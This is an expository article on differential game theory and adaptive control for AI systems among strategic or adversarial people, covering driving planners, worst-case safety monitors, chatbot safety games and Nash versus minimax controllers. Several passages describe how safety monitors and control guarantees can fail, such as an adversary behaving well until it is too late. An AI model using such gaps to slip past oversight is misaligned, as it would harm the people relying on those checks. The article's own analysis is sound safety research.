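# Adaptive and differential game theory for controlling AI systems that face strategic or adversarial actors

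## What differential games and adaptive controllers are

A differential game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which several players continuously steer one shared system, each toward its own goal. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the early 1950s for problems such as a missile chasing an aircraft, and engineers now use it in areas such as automated driving and network security. An adaptive controller is a control program that changes its decision rule during operation as data arrive. Both ideas are relevant to AI systems that act among people or programs that respond to them and may try to make them fail. Such systems include robots, road vehicles, chatbots, and software agents that call tools such as a browser or a payment service.

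### A neighbour who reacts

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a driver who is about to pass a truck in the other lane of a highway. A second car comes up fast from behind and tries to cut in ahead at the last moment, barely missing the truck. An automated car in the first driver's place could brake at once, which would give the other car room to finish cutting in, or accelerate, which might close the gap soon enough to deter the other driver.

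Most planning software of that time worked as a pipeline in which one module forecast the paths of nearby cars and another planned around those paths as if the automated car could not affect them. In the truck scene, no single forecast can be right, because what the other driver does depends on what the automated car does. If the forecast is that the driver will cut in, the car brakes every time, even when holding its speed would have led the driver to stay back. Roboticists call this over-cautious failure the "frozen robot". If the forecast is that the driver will stay back, the car may hold its speed and collide.

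Some designers overcorrected by modelling the human as someone who sees the car's whole future path and accommodates it. The planner could then pick whatever path drew the most convenient response. Fisac and colleagues point out that this reverses the old mistake, because the human driver now plans around a car whose path is treated as fixed. The resulting cars drove too aggressively.

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, measured the difference in 30 simulated lane changes, with learned models of human driving controlling the surrounding cars. The best established planner that forecast first and planned afterwards scored 54.28 out of 100. Their own planner, which repeatedly adjusts the car's plan and the neighbours' likely responses to each other, scored 70.03. Part of the gap arose because the new planner also had better candidate manoeuvres to choose from. With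 the same candidates and a fixed forecast that every neighbour keeps its speed, the score was 63.40. A fairer estimate of what the game adds is therefore between six and seven points, and only where drivers compete for the same space. On a broad set of routine scenes, the fixed forecast scored slightly higher, 88.53 to 87.36.

### State, policy and cost

Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, defines the state as the list of numbers that contains everything needed to predict the system's future, provided the future inputs are known. For two cars it might hold both positions, speeds and headings. The dynamics are the rule that carries the state forward:

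x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here x is the state, u is the controller's action and d is the other player's action. Both actions affect how the state changes, so neither player can plan without considering the other. When time runs continuously, a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), replaces the step-by-step rule, and the game is called a differential game. The step-by-step version is called a dynamic game.

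A policy is a rule that maps what a player knows now to its next action. A policy uses feedback, meaning that the player measures the state, acts, and measures again, so a surprise at one moment changes the action at the next. An open-loop plan is instead a list of actions that the player fixes at the start and carries out whatever happens.

Each player also tries to minimize a cost or, equivalently, maximize a reward, usually added up over time. In Fisac and colleagues' formulation, the car's reward can include travel time, fuel, comfort, courtesy and safety. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which Starr calls "total conflict". All other games are general-sum. Two drivers at a merge are in a general-sum game because each wants to go first but neither wants a crash.

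In a zero-sum game no player ever gains by announcing a strategy in advance, but in a nonzero-sum game a player can. Starr's example is a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers a football game and the other a fashion show. Whoever commits first gets their preferred outing, because the other's best reply is to come along. Turn signals are useful partly for the same reason, but signalling a turn would be a bad idea for an aircraft chased by a missile.

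An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is also called a saddle point. Starr warns against calling an equilibrium "optimal", because in a general-sum game all players can often do better by cooperating.

The same terms apply to conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a chatbot and its user as players in a dynamic game. The chatbot's actions are its words or online operations, and the user's actions are prompts, ratings, or steps in the outside world such as a purchase. The state combines the condition of the world, the chatbot's internal record of the conversation, and the user's beliefs and intentions, which the chatbot cannot observe. For a car, most of the function f comes from physics, but nobody has an equation for how a person's intentions change after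 reading a paragraph, so a designer has to learn that part from data.

### Working backwards from the end

The standard way to compute a feedback policy is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backward. At that step each player has one action left, so each possible state is a one-shot game. The designer solves each game and records every player's resulting loss. One step earlier, the loss from an action is its immediate loss plus the loss recorded for the state it leads to, so each state is again a one-shot game. Repeating the procedure back to the start gives an action for every state at every time, including states that arise only because a player made a mistake.

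The number of states makes the full game hard to solve. Two cars in Fisac and colleagues' simulation need eight numbers to describe them. If each number could take just twenty values, the table would have 25.6 billion rows, before counting actions. The researchers therefore solved a coarser game with fewer variables, in ten steps of half a second, and used its recorded values to guide a second planner that handled the detailed motion over the next half second.

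Working backwards also assumes that all players will play the equilibrium later on, whatever has happened so far. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, but *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr and Ho, 1968) uses a small two-stage game to show how it can mislead in the general-sum case. Solving the game backwards gives each player a loss of 4. If both players must fix their whole sequence of moves at the start, their equilibrium losses are 3 and 2, so both are better off. The ability to react never hurts a lone decision-maker, but it hurts both players here because each knows that the other will reoptimise at the second stage.

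### From pursuit games to learning controllers

Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working largely on US Air Force problems, in 1948. His colleagues kept proposing rules for steering a missile towards an aircraft, then discarding them because someone could always think of a manoeuvre that beat them. He later recalled realising that the question of how to steer the missile had no answer unless one also asked how the aircraft should best evade it (reprinted in MacTutor's online biography, *Rufus Philip Isaacs*). His first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes the problem of a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, finds rudimentary forms of dynamic programming and backward analysis already in that report.

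Mathematicians told Isaacs the work was "Too hard" or "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected it. He left RAND in 1954, and his book, *Differential Games*, did not come out until 1965. By then control theory had developed alongside differential games. In the preface, which MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* reproduces, Isaacs observes that control theory amounts to differential games with one player. He replaced his own terms with "state" and "control" to match that field's usage.

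Isaacs had studied zero-sum games between two players. In *Nonzero-sum differential games*, Starr and Ho (1969) extended the theory to any number of players with different costs, where it is no longer obvious what should count as a solution. They reworked a pursuit problem as a general-sum game and found negotiated outcomes that left both pursuer and evader better off than the saddle point did. *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (Başar and Olsder, 1982) combined the zero-sum and general-sum branches and became the field's classic textbook.

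Adaptive control has a separate history, in which flight control figures prominently. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) surveys it. Adaptive controllers correct themselves when the machine does not behave as the model predicted. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and reward, linked adaptive control to games. Working backwards requires knowing the function f, but reinforcement learning can estimate the same recorded costs from experience. In 2011 Vrabie and Lewis published a method of this kind for solving a zero-sum differential game while the system runs. Researchers are still extending this work, as in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and, for systems with random disturbances, *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite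 Horizons* (2026).

### What "adaptive" can mean

The word covers three different problems, and a method that solves one may do nothing for the others.

A designer may not know the dynamics f, such as how a vehicle responds to its brakes on ice, and must learn them from data. *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) shows that, for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a game built from recorded inputs and outputs has exactly the same feedback equilibria as the game with known dynamics, so the data can replace the missing model. The paper assumes the players' objectives are known, and lists unknown objectives and noisy data among the open problems.

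Learning the opponent's strategy is a separate problem, because a controller may know the physics but not the other driver's intentions. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) updates an estimate of how another player behaves as observations come in. Distelzweig and colleagues use a more limited version, in which the planner keeps a running probability for each neighbouring car that the game model explains the car's motion better than the original forecast does. When that probability falls, the planner shifts back towards the forecast and drives more cautiously.

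The hardest case is an opponent who also learns. *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* (Isaacs, 1955) gives an example small enough to solve, in which a battleship tries to dodge a bomber that has a single bomb. In the simplified version, the ship sits on a row of points and moves one place left or right at each tick, while the bomber's information is always some ticks old. With a delay of one tick, the ship should choose left or right with equal probability, and the bomber then hits half the time. If the ship instead moves left with probability 0.6, the bomber can raise its chance to 0.6 by aiming left. Any fixed plan is worse still, because the bomber always hits once it has worked out the plan.

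With a delay of two ticks, the ship could be at any of three points, but it can't keep the bomber's chance of a hit down to a third, because spreading the odds evenly now makes some later position too predictable. The ship's best policy is to reverse direction with a probability of about 0.38 at each hop, which limits the bomber's chance to about 0.38 as well. The captain could tell the bomber this policy without raising that chance. A captain who steered to exploit the bomber's habits might do better against a careless crew, but would give up that protection against a crew that was studying the captain.

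### Safety and average performance

A system with a low expected cost can still be unsafe. Bajcsy and Fisac separate what people value, which a controller should pursue as far as it can, from what they need, which it must never violate. In control terms, the needs define a failure set, the states that the system must never reach. A safe system stays out of that set at all times, even if entering it would improve comfort or speed.

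The safe set contains only the states from which some policy avoids failure for good, and it is smaller than the set of states that are not yet failures. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards stopped traffic and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop. At a distance of 60 metres the car has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so that state is outside the safe set.

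Now suppose the car ahead is moving at the same speed and its driver may brake at any moment. If that driver can brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared, any gap is enough, ignoring reaction time. If the driver can brake at 8, the gap must be at least 19 metres. This limit on the other player's actions is called the action bound, and the safety guarantee holds only while that player stays within it. The bound is part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a designer claims the system is safe. Within those conditions, the analysis tests the controller against a virtual adversary, an imagined opponent who always does the worst thing allowed, though the real driver need not be hostile. If the designer sets the bounds too wide, the car crawls even in friendly traffic, as Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge.

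A controller's average score can rise even as the controller gets slightly worse at staying out of the failure set. In one of Distelzweig and colleagues' tests on ordinary traffic, ten rounds of game reasoning raised the overall score from 61.88 to 90.92, almost entirely because the car made more progress. Over the same rounds, the score for avoiding collisions fell from 99.29 to 98.93, and the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 97.50 to 95.00.

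The distinction applies to chatbots as well as to braking. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to fetch a bowl. The instruction itself is harmless, and most children would pick a suitable bowl. But a child who microwaves a metal bowl is soon in danger, and by then the chatbot may have no chance to step in. Asking for a microwave-safe bowl at the outset removes the danger while that is still easy to do.

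## Writing an AI system's interaction down as a game

To compute a safe reply for the chatbot in the kitchen example, someone first has to describe the scene as a game. They must decide who the players are, what the state contains and how it changes, which outcomes count as failure, what each player can do, and what each sees before acting. Bajcsy and Fisac work through these choices for human–AI interaction in general. Each choice adds a condition to the final safety guarantee, so anyone judging a finished controller has to review them all.

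### The players

In the safety analysis of a chatbot's interaction with a child, a virtual adversary takes the child's place. The chatbot can't tell a careful child from a careless one, so the analysis assumes a careless one. Bajcsy and Fisac emphasise that this adversary is a worst-case model and includes no estimate of how often real people behave that way.

A designer can also model the person as part of the dynamics instead of as a player. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Bajcsy and Fisac co-wrote, does this for a driver who hears an AI's advice and then steers. A program can learn such a model from recorded outcomes, but the model averages over what people tend to do, so it gives less protection against a rare and dangerous response.

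### The state and how it changes

The chatbot has no direct access to the kitchen or to the child's beliefs and intentions. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore write the safety game on the chatbot's internal state alone, which for a language model is the list of numbers that encodes the conversation so far:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t), h(t), o(t))

Here z is the internal state, a is the chatbot's action, h is the human's action, and o is anything new the chatbot observes, such as a photograph or a web page. Decision theorists call z an information state because it represents every world and state of mind that fit the observations so far. For example, after the child says they have fetched a bowl, z includes both a kitchen with a ceramic bowl and a kitchen with a metal one.

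A neural network already computes the update from one z to the next, so nobody has to write down equations for kitchens or children. But the guarantee now applies to the representation z, and it holds in the kitchen only as far as that representation is accurate. If the network encodes two conversations identically, a policy that depends only on z cannot treat them differently, even when they differ in a way that matters for safety.

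Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount a healthcare case with this kind of fault in *Unsafe at any AUC*. A model allocated extra care using patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of variable hid it.

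### What counts as failure

Bajcsy and Fisac define two failure sets. The true failure set contains every combination of world and human state that violates a critical need, for example because someone is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that produces a racist remark may get no sign that it hurt anyone. They therefore work with the inferred failure set, which contains the internal states in which the AI infers that failure may have occurred. The guarantee covers only this second set, so it does not cover harms that the chatbot cannot recognise.

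The analysis also needs a safety margin, a number that turns negative exactly when the state enters the failure set. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The margin is the balance minus that cost. With a balance of 2,300 dollars and living costs of 2,000, the margin is 300, and a purchase of 400 dollars makes it negative regardless of how the assistant words the order. No equally natural number measures how close a child with a metal bowl is to a fire, so a designer would have to train a model to estimate one.

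Someone also has to supply the list of needs. Bajcsy and Fisac sort the possible ways to do this by whether a need is shared or personal and whether anyone states it.

| Mechanism | Whose need | How the system gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Designers write it down | A ban on dangerous or illegal output |
| Common sense | Everyone's | The model infers it from general knowledge | Metal does not belong in a microwave |
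| Direct feedback | One person's | The user states it | A severe food allergy |
| Need reading | One person's | The model infers it from behaviour | A topic that distresses the user because of past trauma |

A model has to recognize the kitchen hazard mostly through common sense, since no rulebook could list every dangerous pairing of object and appliance. The evidence that a model can do this was anecdotal in 2024. Bajcsy and Fisac gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a transcript in which a chatbot helps a child make popcorn, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 answered that nobody had checked the bowl and that the covered bowl had no vent for steam. This is encouraging, but a few examples can't establish an error rate, and a safety guarantee depends on the cases a model misses. Inferring unstated needs is the most fragile of the four, because a wrong guess gives the user nothing to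 correct.

A useful definition of failure describes effects on people and is specific enough to check. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) contrasts two rules for an automated car. The first, a requirement about doing the job, is that the car must get into the right lane before a turn. The second, a safety rule, forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues more broadly that a system can do exactly what its owners intend and still harm others, so meeting the intent is no evidence of safety. The condition about legal speed also shows how easily an assumption about the other player can enter the definition of failure.

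### The action bound

Bajcsy and Fisac state such assumptions separately in the action bound. In their game, the bound is a function of the internal state. Given the conversation so far, it returns the set of human actions that the chatbot must guard against. In aircraft collision avoidance, physics helps to set the bound because thrust and angle of attack have limits. There are no such limits on what people do in kitchens, so the bound has to come from a judgement about people.

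If the designer allows the child every action in the game, the child might microwave a metal bowl straight after a clear warning. No message, including silence, can rule that out, so the safe set is empty and the analysis yields no recommendation. If the designer instead assumes that the child always does what a sensible adult would, "fetch a bowl" counts as safe, but the guarantee fails if the child picks a metal one.

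Bajcsy and Fisac suggest a setting in between, which excludes harmful actions that people take while aware of the consequences. The chatbot's words then affect what the adversary may do, because they change what the child knows. If the chatbot says "fetch a bowl", the adversary can choose a metal one, but "fetch a microwave-safe bowl, not a metal one" rules that out. The guarantee still assumes that the child understood, which is reasonable for a twelve-year-old but not for a four-year-old.

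A driving example shows more clearly how a wide bound on the adversaries' actions can leave no safe states. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahati, Gibson and Bayen, 2021) places an automated car between two human drivers and treats both as adversaries. The human drivers can accelerate or brake at up to 1.5, and the automated car at up to 2, yet no state is safe. If the front car brakes at 1.5 while the rear car accelerates at 1.5, they accelerate towards each other at a combined 3, whatever the middle car does. If the units are metres per second squared, and the cars are points that start at equal speeds with the outer two 60 metres apart, those two meet after 6.3 seconds.

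Bahati and colleagues then kept the front driver adversarial but replaced the rear one with a standard car-following model, in which only the driver's reaction time is uncertain, and safe states reappeared. They acknowledge that the model will not fit every driver, so the new guarantee fails if the rear driver accelerates into the gap.

The operational design domain covers conditions such as weather and place, as well as the action bound. Khlaaf proposes extending the idea from cars to AI systems generally. The domain would specify the application, the people involved, the points where data and users enter the system, the protected groups it may affect, and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk without such limits. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

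A domain can be limited by permissions as well as by physics. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can steer through a crowded hospital corridor but may not enter it at certain hours. According to the paper, leaving the domain invalidates every later guarantee, however capable the robot is.

People are tempted to apply a guarantee outside the conditions it was established for. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The new aircraft's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

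### What each player sees, and the safe set

With these pieces in place, Bajcsy and Fisac can define the safe set. An internal state is safe if there is an AI policy such that, for all allowed human policies, the interaction never reaches failure:

Safe set = { z(0) : ∃ AI policy, ∀ allowed human policies, ∀ t ≥ 0, z(t) is not in the failure set }

The order of "there is" and "for all" matters. Suppose the child will fetch either a metal bowl or a ceramic one, and the chatbot has to name an appliance. Metal is dangerous in the microwave, and ceramic may crack on the stove. There is a safe instruction for each bowl, but no single instruction is safe for both. If the definition said "for all human policies there is an AI policy", this state would count as safe, because the chatbot could choose its instruction after learning which bowl the child would fetch. With the correct order, the chatbot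 has to commit to a policy before it knows.

A policy, though, is a rule that can respond to what happens. The chatbot can ask whether the bowl is metal and then name the appliance that suits the answer. This policy works for both children, so the state is safe, provided the action bound excludes a wrong answer.

The same definition has a numerical form. The safety value is the smallest margin that the best AI policy can secure against the worst allowed human policy:

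V(z(0)) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, min over t, of margin(z(t))

A state is safe exactly when V is not negative. Computing V is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

In the one-step version of this formula, the AI also acts first within each round, and the adversary replies knowing that action. This order suits a conversation, since the child reads the message before touching the microwave. The opposite order favours the controller. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) describes a version in which the human commits to a whole sequence of actions first and the robot then responds optimally. A value computed that way assumes the controller knows the human's actions in advance, which a chatbot does not. In Bahati and colleagues' traffic model, the order at any instant makes no difference, because each car's acceleration enters the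 equations as a separate term.

The virtual adversary also has better information than any child. Its policy takes the chatbot's internal state as input, and it can choose the most harmful possibility wherever the chatbot is unsure, including which bowl was on the table all along. This makes the analysis more cautious than the real situation requires.

### Adversaries and people with aims of their own

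A designer who models the person as an adversary needs no theory of what people want. The analysis treats likely and unlikely actions alike, so it also protects people whose behaviour is rare in the training data. For some users the assumption is accurate, because they are trying to make the system fail. Bajcsy and Fisac add that such a model would be harder to misuse for manipulation, because it does not predict which response is most probable.

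Assuming the worst case makes a system too cautious around people who are not adversaries. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe an automated car entering a roundabout while a human driver slows to let it in. A worst-case safety monitor still takes over, because the other driver could speed up. A general-sum model, in which the driver wants both to make progress and to avoid a crash, would let the car enter.

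The assumption about the person can be weak. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) assumes that a person who cannot otherwise be sure of staying safe will do something protective, such as slowing down, and that this person thinks the robot might brake. The robot does not need to know what the human wants. Most drivers satisfy these assumptions, but a driver looking at a phone does not.

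Tian and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep the zero-sum game for the safety calculation but use a general-sum model of the other driver to bound that driver's actions. The model assigns a probability to each path the driver might take in response to the car's plan. The monitor discards paths whose probability is below a threshold, finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the rest, and protects the car against anything within those limits. When the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the probabilities even out and the bound widens, at most to everything the other car can physically do. On recorded traffic, this monitor was less conservative than traditional methods.

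This division of labour seems the most sensible for ordinary traffic, since people's aims determine which actions are plausible and the adversary then picks the worst of those. But the bound widens only after the driver has done something unexpected, so a hostile actor can behave well until it is too late to react.

### The wider case for control theory, and the objection to it

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier sees two gaps in the field. Much of its research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise. Researchers also lack an account of how safety measures at different levels affect one another. A badly designed data pipeline, for instance, can undermine even a good filter on the model's output.

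Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour up to government policy. Each layer has its own state, measurable signals and means of control. Perrier models the interaction between two AI systems as a differential game in which each system's state depends on both systems' actions and on random noise, and each system minimises its own expected loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium is harmful, a regulator could change the game by adding penalties, restricting covert communication or forbidding certain actions.

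The paper's worked example shows how far this is from practice. It treats a language model's safety score as a known linear function of the model's weights, plus noise. Textbook methods then give an optimal controller, but a real model's score depends at least on the prompt as well. Perrier calls the example a toy and answers several objections. One is that AI systems are too complex. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. This reply has some force, but robust control protects only against errors within a specified set, and for conversation, specifying that set is the hard part. Another objection is that a system may exploit the wording of a precise objective. Perrier concedes this by replying that every method based on optimisation has the same problem.

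A more basic objection is that language and society have no agreed state or dynamics. Two engineers modeling a conversation may choose entirely different variables, whereas they would choose nearly the same ones for a car. The meaning of a chatbot's internal state also changes whenever its developer retrains it. Advocates of control theory accept much of this. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat the text of a conversation as the state, and say that the rule by which the world turns a model's action into the next piece of text is "itself unmodeled". They consider this level fundamentally harder to govern than the model's internal layers, where an engineer can measure and change the state directly.

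They sample the interaction instead of writing equations for it. In one experiment, they report that five turns of feedback could steer Gemma3-4B, a small language model, across barely half the range of formality in its writing. This measures a limit on control without requiring a theory of conversation. But sampling weakens the "for all" in the definition. A single adversarial opening can leave no outcome that is reachable from every starting point, so the method only requires outcomes to be reachable from 90 percent of them. This is acceptable for adjusting a writing style, but it is a problem for a safety claim because an attacker would begin from the other 10 percent.

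Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that a better model of the software would not be enough, because safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots know how to deal with surprises. An accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a group. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

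Some of this can be described as a game, where a missing organisation is a missing player and an unexpected use is an action outside the bound. But nobody can tell from the mathematics that a player is missing, and Kroll and colleagues note that designers easily assume a smaller set of behaviours than the real system can reach. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves expect only statistical assurances for learned systems in the foreseeable future, because nobody can specify the exact limits of a learned model's uncertainty.

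The objection applies most strongly to a chatbot that anyone may use for anything, and much less to a cooking assistant for adults with a fixed list of appliances, because a designer could write down most of that game and test the rest. Dobbe advises building simpler systems of that kind for many safety-critical uses.

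## Choosing an equilibrium concept

Computing a policy requires both a specification of the game and an assumption about how the other player will act. Equilibrium concepts differ mainly in that assumption, so a designer choosing among them needs to know what each one guarantees when the other player acts differently.

### Saddle points and the order of play

Let J(u, d) be the controller's total cost when it uses policy u and its opponent uses policy d. In a zero-sum game the controller minimises this number and the opponent maximises it. The pair (u*, d*) is a saddle point if, for every allowed u and d,

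J(u*, d) ≤ J(u*, d*) ≤ J(u, d*)

The middle term is the value of the game. The right-hand inequality means that the controller cannot lower its cost against d* by switching policy. The left-hand inequality is the safety guarantee that, as long as the controller keeps to u*, no allowed opponent can push the cost above the value. An opponent who plays badly can only lower the cost. The controller needs a correct bound on what the opponent can do, but no forecast of what it will do. A zero-sum game may have several saddle points, but they all share one value, and u* from one is just as good against d* from another.

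Some games have no saddle point. Suppose the controller picks a number u and the opponent picks a number d, both between −1 and 1, and the cost is (u − d)². The controller wants to match the opponent's number, and the opponent wants to be far from the controller's. If the controller picks first, its best choice is 0. The opponent then picks 1 or −1, and the cost is 1. If the opponent picks first, the controller copies the number and the cost is 0.

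In a differential game the players face a choice like this at every instant. Let L be the cost per unit of time, f the dynamics, and p the gradient of the value, which measures how fast the value changes as the state moves. Isaacs's condition requires that, for every state and every p,

min over u, max over d, of [L + p·f] = max over d, min over u, of [L + p·f]

When the condition holds, along with some smoothness assumptions, the game has a value and neither player gains by reacting an instant after the other. The condition fails for L = (u − d)², and over one second of play the slightest advantage in reaction time decides whether the controller's total loss is 1 or 0. The condition holds whenever the bracket splits into a part containing only u and a part containing only d, which is why the order of play did not matter in Bahati and colleagues' traffic model. It tends to fail when the outcome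 depends on whether two actions match, as when one player must guess which way the other will swerve.

A designer who cannot establish the condition should assume in the analysis that the opponent moves second, as Bajcsy and Fisac do. In the example, choosing u = 0 keeps the cost at or below 1 whoever moves first, and an opponent who secretly flips a coin to choose between 1 and −1 can keep the average cost at 1 or more.

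### Open-loop and feedback Nash equilibria

In a general-sum game each player has its own cost, J1 or J2. A pair of policies (γ1*, γ2*) is a Nash equilibrium if

J1(γ1*, γ2*) ≤ J1(γ1, γ2*) for every γ1, and J2(γ1*, γ2*) ≤ J2(γ1*, γ2) for every γ2

Each inequality holds the other player's policy fixed. The first means that the controller can't do better by changing its own policy if the other player plays γ2*. Neither inequality limits how badly the controller can do if the other player plays any other policy.

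The equilibrium also depends on whether the players use open-loop plans or feedback. *Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in deterministic LQ games* (Engwerda, 2006) treats open-loop plans as binding commitments that some authority enforces. For feedback policies, *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) requires the equilibrium to remain one if the game restarts at any later time from any state.

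A small example shows the difference. Two robots push a cart back to a mark on the floor. The cart's distance from the mark is x, each robot's push is u1 or u2, and the cart moves according to

dx/dt = u1 + u2

Robot i tries to minimize the integral over time of x² + ui², which penalizes both the cart's distance from its target and the robot's own effort. Each robot sets ui = −kx, where k is its gain, and the cart starts at x = 1. If both robots use the same gain, the distance shrinks as e^(−2kt), and the integral is (1 + k²)/(4k) for each robot.

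That cost is lowest at k = 1, where it is 0.5 for each robot. This is the joint optimum but not an equilibrium, because a robot that cuts its gain to 0.414 while its partner stays at 1 lowers its own cost to 0.414 and raises its partner's to 0.707. In the feedback Nash equilibrium, both robots use a gain of 1/√3, or 0.577, and each robot's cost is also 0.577. In the open-loop equilibrium, the planned pushes correspond to a gain of 0.707, and each robot's cost is 0.530.

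Both robots would thus be better off if neither could react. In the feedback game, a robot that slacks leaves the cart further from the mark, and its partner sees this and pushes harder. A robot therefore loses less by slacking than it would against a fixed plan. Starr and Ho found the same effect in their two-stage game, and it gets worse with more players. With ten robots, the open-loop cost is 24 percent below the feedback cost, and the gap approaches the 29 percent that Başar and Zhu derive for very large groups of identical players.

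The open-loop plan is much more fragile, though. If the second robot breaks down at the start, the first robot's plan moves the cart halfway to the mark and stops there, and the cost keeps growing over time. With the feedback policy, the first robot brings the cart all the way to the mark at a cost of 1.155, compared with a minimum of 1 for a robot working alone. The feedback policy is still designed for a partner that will do its share from then on.

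### The equations for larger systems

Cars and robots have states with many components, so the gains become matrices. Engwerda, van den Broek and Schumacher (2000), in *Feedback Nash equilibria in uncertain infinite time horizon differential games*, give the general equations for N players with linear dynamics and quadratic costs:

dx/dt = Ax + B1u1 + … + BNuN

Ji = ∫ (xᵀQi x + Σj ujᵀRij uj) dt

Here Qi sets how much player i cares about each part of the state, and Rij how much it cares about player j's effort. The designer looks for symmetric matrices X1, …, XN that satisfy, for every player i,

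Xi Acl + Aclᵀ Xi + Qi + Σj Xj Sij Xj = 0

where Acl = A − Σj Bj Rjj⁻¹ Bjᵀ Xj and Sij = Bj Rjj⁻¹ Rij Rjj⁻¹ Bjᵀ. These are the coupled Riccati equations. They are coupled because Acl, which describes how the state moves once everyone applies their policy, contains every player's matrix. Player i's policy is ui = −Rii⁻¹ Biᵀ Xi x, and its cost is x(0)ᵀ Xi x(0). The solution counts only if Acl is stable, meaning that the state returns to zero. For the cart, the equations reduce to 1 − k1² − 2k1k2 = 0 and 1 − k2² − 2k1k2 = 0, which give the gain of 1/√3.

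Engwerda and colleagues caution that this result only considers deviations that keep the whole system stable. They cite an example from 1976 in which a player does better by abandoning that restriction while the other sticks to the equilibrium. A designer can reasonably assume that a partner wants a stable system, but an attacker may want an unstable one.

### When the partner is an adversary

Now replace the second robot with an adversary that pushes with force d, so that dx/dt = u + d. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the integral of

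x² + u² − g²d²

The number g sets how expensive pushing is for the adversary. Engwerda and colleagues' equation for a worst-case design becomes 1 − X² + X²/g² = 0 here, so the controller's minimax gain is

X = 1/√(1 − 1/g²)

At g = 2 the gain is 1.155. The gain grows without limit as g falls towards 1, and there is no solution when g is 1 or less, because the objective then penalizes the adversary's effort no more than the controller's.

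The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the controller plays u = −Xx, then for any push d at all,

x² + u² − g²d² + d(Xx²)/dt = −(gd − Xx/g)²

The right-hand side is never positive. Integrating over time shows that at g = 2 the controller's own cost, the integral of x² + u², is at most 1.155 x(0)² plus four times the integral of d². This bound holds however the adversary behaves.

The table compares the two controllers' own costs from x = 1 against different opponents.

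| What the other player does | Nash controller (gain 0.577) | Minimax controller (gain 1.155) |
|---|---|---|
| Helps, with gain 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.674 |
| Nothing | 1.155 | 1.010 |
| Pushes the cart away with 0.5x | 8.62 | 1.78 |
| Pushes the cart away with 0.6x | No limit | 2.10 |
| Pushes the cart away with 1.2x | No limit | No limit |

Against an opponent who pushes with +kx, the Nash controller loses control of the cart once k exceeds 0.577, and the minimax controller does so only once k exceeds 1.155. This added caution raises the control cost only modestly in this example. The minimax controller's cost is 17 percent higher than the Nash controller's when the other player helps, and 1 percent above the best possible cost when the other player does nothing. A more cautious design with g = 1.1 has a gain of 2.4, and its cost when the other player does nothing rises to 1.41.

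The adversary in the last row of the table uses unlimited effort, so the guaranteed ceiling is also infinite. That row is consistent with the guarantee, but the guarantee provides no useful limit there. To get a finite ceiling, we have to argue that real opponents' effort is limited, just as we would have to justify an action bound.

### When there are several equilibria

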